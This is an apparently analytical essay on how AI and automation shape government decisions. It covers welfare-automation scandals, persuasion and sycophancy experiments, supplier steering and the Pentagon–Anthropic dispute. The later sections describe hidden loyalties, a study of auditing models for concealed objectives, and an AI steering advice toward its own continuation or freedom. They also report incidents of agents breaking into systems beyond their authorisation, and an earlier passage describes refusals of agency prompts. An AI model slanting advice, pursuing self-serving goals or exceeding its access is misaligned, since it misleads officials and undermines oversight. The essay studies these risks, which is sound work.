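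Frontline staff may well have trusted the computer, but automation bias seems a poor explanation for the senior decisions. An official who deletes the word "averaging" from a brief has understood the objection to averaging, and in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain someone with legal training had told the organisation what was wrong. By then, admitting the error meant paying refunds, losing savings or acknowledging unsafe convictions. People chose the policies, and automation made them easier to sustain because it produced accusations with little effort and made those accusations seem neutral. In a statement published by the Post Office (2025), its chair, Nigel Railton, attributed the harm there to choices that "lots of people" had made over two decades.

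None of these cases is an example of an AI system taking control. Robodebt averaged income figures, Horizon added up Post Office branch accounts, and MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules. The Dutch risk model learned from data, but it selected cases for staff to examine.

The cases do bear on the second half of the test for capture, whether an institution can readily notice and undo its errors. Australia's government could have stopped Robodebt at any time, and it did stop relying on averaging alone within weeks of deciding to. Until then it had been unwilling to stop, rather than unable. That difference hardly matters to a recipient with a false debt, but it matters to someone designing safeguards, because an audit that reports only to the department will not help if the department already knows about the errors.

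Michigan also had some difficulty changing its system. In its response to a state audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) complained that an ageing system and dependence on the vendor had limited its ability to make necessary changes. The agency had an interest in blaming software it had inherited, but it had also awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract for a replacement, which it expected to take two years to put into operation.

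### What forced a correction

Successful individual appeals seldom changed the rule. An Australian recipient who persuaded a tribunal that income averaging was wrong could have that debt set aside, but the automated system still used averaging for everyone else. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not public, so other recipients could not cite them. The royal commission wanted the important ones published and brought to senior officials' attention.

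The errors became hard to defend when people put many cases together. Group lawsuits did this in Britain and Michigan, and in the Netherlands a lawyer, journalists and politicians compared what had happened to different families. Each accused person could see only their own suspicious result, while the organisations had all the results but treated them as separate instances of dishonesty. Courts and inquiries could also compel the organisations to hand over documents, which made their internal warnings public.

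We know about these four cases because they were exposed, so they cannot show how often such failures come to light. Their simplicity helped to expose them. Once outsiders knew that Robodebt averaged annual income, anyone with a year's payslips could show the mistake by hand. A claimant could not check a language model's summary of an eighty-page file that way. Whether future failures would be as reversible is a separate question.

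Even governments that had the worst scandals have been slow to disclose more of the systems they use. In 2024, the Dutch national audit office found that only 5% of the AI systems public bodies reported to it were in the country's public register, as cited by Mark and Morison.

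## Can a language model change what an official concludes?

A language model can change what people think about a policy and how they would spend public money. The largest changes came when researchers told the model to persuade people or gave it a hidden political slant. When a model only gave people advice about a donation, the amounts they donated did not reliably change. Nearly all the participants were members of the public in paid online studies, so nobody knows how large the effects would be on officials.

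A chatbot could influence an official who uses it to prepare advice on rent control in three ways. It might argue for a position over several messages. It might summarise forty studies and make one conclusion look natural through what it includes and stresses. Or, if the prompt suggests that the minister likes rent control, it might fit its answer to that preference, which is a form of sycophancy.

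### Persuasion in conversation

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested models with a hidden slant. They randomly gave each of 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The researchers created the slant by adding hidden instructions to each message.

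In one task, participants played a mayor who had to divide leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, got the model's feedback, chatted with it and then made a final split. The largest changes, in percentage points of the budget, were among people whose model leaned the other way:

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
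| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Given $10 million to divide, the average Democrat in the first row would have taken about $840,000 away from education and welfare after a short chat. Some of these changes might have happened with any chatbot. Those Democrats differed most clearly from people who used the neutral model on education and veterans' services, and the Republicans did so on education and public safety.

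Participants also gave opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. The conservative model made Democrats more supportive of conservative positions. The liberal model did not increase support for liberal positions more than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral model also moved people of both parties in that direction. A model can therefore change opinions even without a deliberate slant.

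Only 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and those who did were swayed about as much as those who didn't. People who rated their own knowledge of AI above average were less affected in a few comparisons, most clearly Democrats discussing conservative topics. This is weak evidence that training officials would help, because the researchers did not assign AI knowledge at random and few participants claimed to have it.

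*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

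| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance for pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them also spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

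The models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

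An official could in principle check the 37 claims made in a 15-minute conversation, but at five minutes each, this would take about three hours.

Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the shift from talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about a minister's long-term views, but less so about a refusal that an official signs the same afternoon after consulting one.

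Officials may also be harder to move because they know more. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people with relatively little knowledge of the issue and 5.4 among those with relatively more. This suggests knowledge helps people resist persuasion somewhat, although a well-informed survey participant is not a specialist with ten years' experience of the subject. Specialists also tend to hear from people on both sides, whereas each of these conversations was with a single persuader.

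Warning people that a model is politically biased can make it less persuasive. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT an economic belief that they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Among participants who saw no warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16 to 40%). The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

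The warning helped people to resist, although noticing the bias had not helped Fisher and colleagues' participants. This may be because the warning came before the conversation and told people that the model was against their own side. Fisher's participants reported the bias only afterwards, and those who felt the strongest push may have been the most likely to notice it, which would hide any protection that noticing gave. If the economists are right, the warning also had a drawback, because the people who resisted the model held on to a mistake.

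### Why advice about a donation made little difference

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about another topic, a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, raised it by 21.3 pence.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no such increase. Their participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without advice. Participants rated ChatGPT much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average donation was £25.8 after AI advice,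 £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers, so it could have missed a modest effect. By a simple calculation, its results are consistent with AI advice changing the average donation by anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1, compared with no advice.

The instructions probably explain much of the contrast. Claude was told to raise donations and had a strategy of giving concrete facts about what each gift would achieve. The other model was told only that someone would ask for advice. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, close to the £35.9 that human advisers suggested. When asked directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it seems to have adapted to the person and pushed much less.

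The studies differed in other ways too. Giving away part of £1 is easier than giving away part of £97. Maier and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI, and those who got advice had named an amount before the chat, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

An average can also stay the same while individual decisions change in opposite directions, as happened with the Dane County judge's use of cash bail. This probably happened less in the donation study, because people's first amounts strongly predicted their final ones.

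If a model's influence depends mainly on its instructions, an assistant that officials use for general advice may have little effect on the overall direction of their decisions. The same model could have a much larger effect if a supplier or an insider instructed it to favour one outcome, and officials might not see those instructions.

### What a summary can leave out

Officials may rarely argue with chatbots. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from public datasets and found political content in 3.9% of them. In those conversations, people asked for information, drafts or help with documents far more often than they gave opinions. The sample was not representative, and it was not drawn from officials. But if officials use chatbots similarly, what a model includes in a summary could matter more than how well it debates.

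A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose there are twelve equally good studies of a housing policy, six suggesting that it works and six that it doesn't. An official starts out undecided, and each study should double the odds in the direction it points. After all twelve, the official should still be undecided. A summary that describes four of the favourable studies and one unfavourable one gives

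odds that the policy works = 2^(4 − 1) = 8 to 1

which is a probability of 89%. (The numbers are invented.) The official could look up all five studies and find that the summary had described each one correctly. To discover the problem, the official would have to look for the seven it left out.

Emphasis can have a similar effect. Fisher and colleagues found that the three models in the budget conversations stressed different aspects of the budget. The conservative model wrote more about security and safety, and the liberal one more about fairness and economics. They found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the models used, such as appeals to values or authority. A fact-check would not detect the difference in emphasis, since a city does need both police and schools.

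The best test of summaries themselves comes from internet search. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on four publicly debated topics, with or without an AI-generated summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not on support for policies. These participants had other material besides the summary, as does the official with an eighty-page file.

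A model may also introduce a slant that nobody asked for. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examines how models change the framing of a text when they summarise it. It cites research by Choi and colleagues in which experts accepted language models' suggestions with little revision. If officials do the same, a change of emphasis in a summary could pass into the advice a minister reads.

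### Answers that depend on who is asking

AI guidance for officials often recommends telling the chatbot who the work is for. In one AlgorithmWatch test of this practice, the prompt came from a policy analyst who needed replies to two politicians' offices before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. Both offices wanted to know what the evidence most strongly supported. The model wrote in its reply to Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and in its reply to Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU that it favoured caution about regulation. Both replies gave the confidence level as medium.

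The two emails differed in more than the politician's name. In them, Esken's office worried that large companies would entrench their power, while Merz's office worried about the burden of compliance. The prompt also asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the politician's identity from that of the stated worry. This makes little difference for the politicians, because the two offices would have received different verdicts on the same evidence, and neither would have seen the other's.

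In a second test, the model rated the strength of an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power. It gave the argument 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the same words were attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation. The model's explanation was that the foundation opposes nuclear power, so the attribution was implausible. That is a fair reason to doubt who wrote the argument, but a poor reason to rate it as weaker. Many people would take an argument more seriously if it had convinced an opponent.

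These tests were small and exploratory, and AlgorithmWatch reports that similar changes often made no difference. Loi, who co-wrote the AlgorithmWatch report, describes the work on sources in more detail in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026). Loi ran 26 evaluations of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and the ratings did not change in eight of them. The ratings within a run were not independent, and the same model asked the questions and judged the results. Loi concludes that the tests produced a hypothesis, not a general estimate of the effect.

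*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence that models adapt to the person asking. The study collected 30,990 responses from six leading models to standard political questionnaires, and varied only what the asker said about their identity. All six leaned left by default. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that such questionnaires partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to the tester's inferred identity, so a single score can't describe its politics. A ministry that tested a chatbot once, with neutral wording, could therefore miss how it answers an official who mentions a minister's party.

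An official who knows about sycophancy can only partly allow for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses a theoretical model of an AI adviser whose objective combines accuracy with how well off the user feels. The adviser tilts its messages towards what the user would like to believe. Naive users mistake the tilt for information. Sophisticated users correct for it but still learn less, because the messages vary less with the facts. In the extreme case, a chatbot tells every supporter of regulation that the evidence favours regulation, whatever the evidence shows, so an official who knew this would not be fooled but would learn nothing from the answer.

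### When many offices consult the same model

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot brought people with different views closer together. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart, as one might expect if it supports whatever they already think.

The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions out of a set of thirty, such as forecasting a company's earnings, dividing money with a stranger or rating a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation. They first said which way they were leaning. Then, depending on the decision, they chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with a more sycophantic one or went straight to their final choice. To compare different kinds of decision, the researchers measured everything in standard deviations, a unit based on how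 much people's choices normally vary. The effect of the ordinary chatbot on the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was

change in gap = change among those leaning up − change among those leaning down = −0.113 − 0.103 ≈ −0.22

Without a chat, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations, so the chatbot reduced it by roughly a fifth, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning. The other 38% apparently included points that people had not thought of. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the supporting share rose to 77% and the gap was about the same as without a chat. Sycophancy therefore had an effect, but at ordinary levels the information outweighed it.

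This convergence was partly an improvement. On tasks with a correct answer, the errors of people who used the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Two officials with opposite instincts should also end up closer together after reading the same good briefing. But people who consult the same source pick up the same mistakes. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials may appear to agree only because they put similar questions to similar chatbots. Nobody seems to have measured this inside a government.

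Correlated error, the same mistake in many offices at once, is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose ten offices must each decide whether a new kind of medical evidence meets a legal test, and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is

0.05^10 ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

If all ten follow one model that is wrong 5% of the time, the chance is 1 in 20.

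| | Ten independent offices | Ten offices following one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of offices that are wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 20 |

The average number of mistakes is the same, and with the shared model there is a 95% chance that no office makes one. But when the model is wrong, every office is wrong too, and a claimant who moves to another district will get the same wrong answer. A government that looked only at average accuracy would miss this risk.

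Real offices fall somewhere between the two columns. Officials who work independently still share laws, training and assumptions, so the chance that all ten are wrong is much higher than one in 10 trillion. Offices that share a model may word their questions differently and get different answers, and some officials will catch its mistakes. If each office has an independent 20% chance of catching the error, the chance that all ten are wrong falls from 1 in 20 to

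0.05 × 0.8^10 ≈ 1 in 186

and if each has a 50% chance, it falls to about 1 in 20,000. Even a modest amount of independent checking helps a great deal. But this calculation assumes that officials miss errors for unrelated reasons. If they all read the same persuasive summary, they may all miss the same thing.

Shared errors are also harder to notice. When nine offices award a benefit and one refuses it in similar cases, a claimant's lawyer can ask why. If all ten refuse it, the refusals look like settled practice.

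## Who could steer government decisions through the models it buys?

Suppliers, governments, insiders, foreign powers and perhaps AI systems could steer official decisions through the models governments buy. Most of the evidence concerns open steering. Suppliers publish limits on how customers may use their models, and the US government has tried to dictate some of the models' values and remove some of the limits. Experiments suggest that covert steering could be hard to detect, but no case of it in a government appears to be public.

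### How a supplier sets the defaults

A developer's written principles reach an agency through the model's training, but suppliers can also set defaults in other ways. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the ways Anthropic does this for its model Claude. The commercial version includes software that looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also accept a usage policy, a contract term that prohibits certain uses.

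Anthropic has less control over Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security agencies. The monitoring software there only records risk scores, and Anthropic can't see those or the agencies' prompts. It also has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy, so if an agency broke the policy, the model would keep answering unless its training led it to refuse.

Such refusals have affected at least one agency. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. A refusal can hold up work, but it is obvious to the official, unlike a change of emphasis.

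Model updates can also change an agency's defaults. On Pentagon systems, a Claude model stays the same until a new one replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test each replacement first. A benefits office that uses a model over the internet may have less say over when the supplier retires the version the office tested. In an invented example, the old version drafts refusals for 30% of claims and the new one for 33%. Over 10,000 claims, that is 300 more draft refusals. But a caseworker with 40 claims a week would see about 13 draft refusals instead of 12, and the weekly number varies by about three by chance. Only someone who compared the two versions, or counted draft refusals across the whole office, would be likely to notice the change.

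Suppliers may set these defaults to help renew contracts, to avoid blame for harm or, in some cases, because they have convictions about what their models should do. A company that charges an agency for results could also profit from changing the agency's decisions. So far, the public evidence shows declared limits and accidental refusals, but not a supplier secretly tuning a model to change what a government decides.

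### What makes it hard to leave

A supplier's defaults matter more when replacing the supplier is expensive. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offered their services to the US government for as little as $1, a price smaller companies could not match. Privacy International expects proprietary features to make it difficult for the government to switch suppliers later, as happened with earlier suppliers such as IBM and Oracle.

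The cost builds up as staff adapt their work to a model. Imagine an agency that has built 60 small tools around one model, and that moving each to another would take 80 hours of staff time at $75 an hour. The switching cost is

60 × 80 × 75 = $360,000

A rival of equal quality would be worth choosing only if it saved the agency more than $360,000 over the contract. The agency will therefore tolerate inconvenience worth roughly that much from its present supplier, whether as higher prices or as defaults it dislikes.

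Building tools in-house does not always avoid this dependence. Consult, which the British government developed to sort responses to public consultations, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. USAi, a US government platform, reduces the dependence somewhat by giving agencies access to models from several companies under one agreement.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, an unplanned test of how quickly agencies could drop a supplier's models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and within a week the Treasury had lost access to Anthropic's models. The health department said it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies" and look for alternatives. The Pentagon had six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

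Civilian agencies could evidently stop using Claude quickly, though the court's account does not show how much work they lost or whether they had used it for anything they could not easily do another way. The military seems to have found it harder to stop. According to *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker and citing the broadcaster CNBC, the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with the company had collapsed.

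### Whose values come with the model?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare dependence on advanced AI with dependence on SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. A state that controls such a network can threaten to exclude others. They identify three points of control in AI: chip supply, the cloud companies that run the models, and access to the models. When another country restricts chips or cloud services, the affected government knows it is under pressure.

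A model's values can influence government decisions without anyone making a threat, so officials may not think of the effect as foreign influence. The "normative centralization" that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn about could therefore happen unnoticed.

The draft gives little indication of how much authority moves to developers. A developer's principle on how to discuss euthanasia, for example, may have no bearing on whether a claimant qualifies for a disability payment. To show that such principles affect government decisions, someone would have to run the same cases through models with different principles and see whether officials' decisions changed, and the draft does not include such a test.

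Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also suggest open-weight models as a counterweight. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A government that can download them can run the model on its own computers, adapt its behaviour and keep the same version for as long as it likes. One capable member of a regional or language group could adapt a model for the rest, so not every country needs the expertise. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that randomly chosen citizens can help write a model's principles, and cite research in which models trained on such principles were about as safe as the developer's own and less biased.

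They give three reasons this counterweight is limited: the chips still come from a few companies, commercial suppliers offer support and guarantees that make them easier to buy from, and a group of countries would still have to agree on whose values to use.

An open-weight model also carries the effects of its original developer's training. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center is part of a rival government, so independent replication would be useful. But if the result is right, an agency that downloads such a model avoids the supplier's control over access and updates but still gets the slant from the supplier's training, at least until someone retrains the model.

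### The US order on neutral models

Governments can also use their buying power to decide what values a model has. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

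A supplier can meet the neutrality condition partly through disclosure, for example by publishing the standing instructions its model receives before each conversation. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't correct the breach, the agency can end the contract and charge it for removing the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

OMB's guidance followed in December 2025. Agencies must obtain at least the supplier's usage policy, documentation about the model, advice for users and a way for users to report answers that break the two conditions. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

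One argument for the order is that a public buyer may specify what it is buying. The concern about slant also has some basis, since all six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests leaned left by default. The disclosure requirements could help an agency find out what choices its supplier has made.

But there is no agreed test of neutrality, and the order gives the government of the day a say in what counts as ideology. The order's examples of ideology, such as diversity programmes and critical race theory, are ideas that the administration opposes. A supplier that could lose a contract and have to pay for removing its model has reason to tone down answers that officials might dislike, even accurate ones. For example, if an official asks whether a benefits rule discriminates against a minority, the model might give less space to the evidence that it does. This effect is possible, but showing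 that it has happened would require asking the same questions of versions of a model from before and after the order.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what Pentagon staff could use Claude for. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some offensive cyber operations and intelligence work, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human involvement. The Pentagon knew about these limits when it gave the company a high-level security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

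That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would either label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump issued his order to the agencies, and Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March under two separate laws.

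Two federal courts have since reached opposite results. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also ruled that the designation did not meet the first law's definition, which requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

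In September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The second law covers sabotage or unwanted manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, so the majority did not require a hostile motive. It was enough that Anthropic's training could limit what the military could do, even if the company could not touch the model after delivery. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

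The courts also drew different conclusions from much the same record. The California judge thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority in Washington thought the government was responding to the refusal of a contract term. The majority asked only whether the Pentagon's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

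Some of its evidence looks weak next to the California court's findings. Steptoe lists two main items, the refusals at the health agency and a claim that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The refusals came from the commercial version, and Anthropic resolved them. The claim came from a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another software company. The executive's concern is unclear from the record, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

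On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

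As of 20 November 2026, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but a permanent injunction blocked the wider ban. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions the California court described, though he may have been referring to terms that Anthropic had offered to drop.

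### Who may set the limits?

Anthropic bases its case partly on knowledge of its product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said Anthropic did not object to particular military operations, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

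The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint must control the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power" over operations. Michael said in a court declaration that the company had expected the department to call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If so, a supplier would have had a say in a decision while an operation was under way. The California court saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

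Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the government's argument with less hostility. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. Thayer objects to a supplier selling the military something essential and then keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders cannot plan around software that might refuse a task.

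The Pentagon has also said that it does not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By his account, the limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But accepting them would still have meant that a company could set limits on the military's use of its model, and later limits might matter more.

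Anthropic's argument seems stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because a manufacturer is well placed to say what its product cannot do safely. Whether surveillance law has fallen behind is a political question, on which a company has no special authority. But "any lawful use" is reassuring only if the law is adequate and somebody can tell when the military breaks it, which is difficult when the work is secret. Congress could settle both issues by writing the limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier to the same rules.

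The dispute is not an example of decision capture, because Anthropic stated its limits in a contract and the Pentagon objected to them and set about replacing the model. It could seek a replacement partly because other companies were willing to sell on its terms. If every capable supplier had set the same limits, the Pentagon would have had much less choice.

The concern about training also applies to every supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A company that accepts all lawful uses still trains its model, and an agency has no more insight into how that training affects a summary than it would with a company that sets limits. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests the ruling could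 let agencies exclude other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. Such exclusions would discourage suppliers from declaring limits but do little to reveal the undeclared effects of training.

### Hidden loyalties and the need for cooperation

A hidden loyalty is a model's concealed tendency to serve someone other than its legitimate users. An employee of the developer might plant one for money or a political cause, a senior executive might do so to gain influence over customers, and a foreign intelligence service might recruit someone with access to do it. In a ministry, such a model could behave normally in almost every case and slant its advice only on a subject that mattered to whoever it secretly served.

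Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An agency that buys a closed commercial model usually has much the same access as the fourth team. The experiment involved a single model, and the teams knew there might be something to find, so it gives only a rough idea of the odds of detection. It also tested an artificial goal rather than loyalty to a person or state.

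Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that hidden loyalties could help a small group to seize a state. They reason that people who take or abuse power have always needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If AI systems could do this work, leaders would need less cooperation.

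A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose an unlawful plan needs N officials to comply, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that the plan goes ahead is

P = 0.95^N

This is about 0.6% with 100 officials and 60% with ten. Real officials influence one another, and leaders can often replace someone who refuses, so the figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

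Davidson and colleagues describe two routes besides hidden loyalties. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems that obey him personally, or a few people at a leading developer could have sole access to capabilities nobody else can match. All three routes depend on AI that can replace people in much of the planning, administration and use of force.

That is one reason to doubt how soon the danger could arise. Armies still need large numbers of people, and a system that drafts orders cannot replace the soldiers needed to hold a capital city. Rival agencies and companies would have their own AI, which could help them detect or resist a plot. A hidden loyalty would also have to survive testing by the developer and the customer, as well as each change of version, and the plotters could not rehearse openly. The argument is also based on scenarios, so it includes no estimate of how often such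 attempts would occur or succeed.

Another objection is that the need for human cooperation is a less dependable safeguard than the argument implies, because soldiers and officials have taken part in many coups. A model trained to refuse clearly unlawful orders could in some cases be harder to intimidate than they are. This complicates the dispute over usage limits, since a supplier's restrictions give a private company some power over the state, but a model that always complies leaves one fewer point at which an abuse of state power could be refused.

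### Could the system steer for its own ends?

An AI system with its own goals, such as staying in use or getting more freedom, could gain a good deal from advising a government. Officials decide which systems to buy, how much to spend on inspecting them, what data they can use and when to replace them. Small changes in the system's advice on any of these decisions could serve its goals. The system would not need formal authority if ministers usually followed its summaries.

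To steer decisions itself, a model would need goals that persisted from one conversation to the next and some grasp of which advice would serve them. Many office tools begin each session with no memory of the last, which would make a sustained effort difficult. But copies of a model share the same training, so they could slant their advice in the same direction across many offices without communicating.

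Developers now assess part of this risk. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers whether the model might use its access to manipulate an organisation's systems or decisions. The company judged the overall risk to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic was judging its own product and has since released more capable models, so the assessment is weak reassurance about the models agencies can buy today.

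In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. In July, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites.

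These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably keep capable agents within set limits, but they do little to show that AI systems steer governments. The agents were working on technical tasks, and in the Hugging Face case, trying to do well in the evaluation explains their behaviour better than any political aim. Probing a government website is also very different from influencing the official who runs it.

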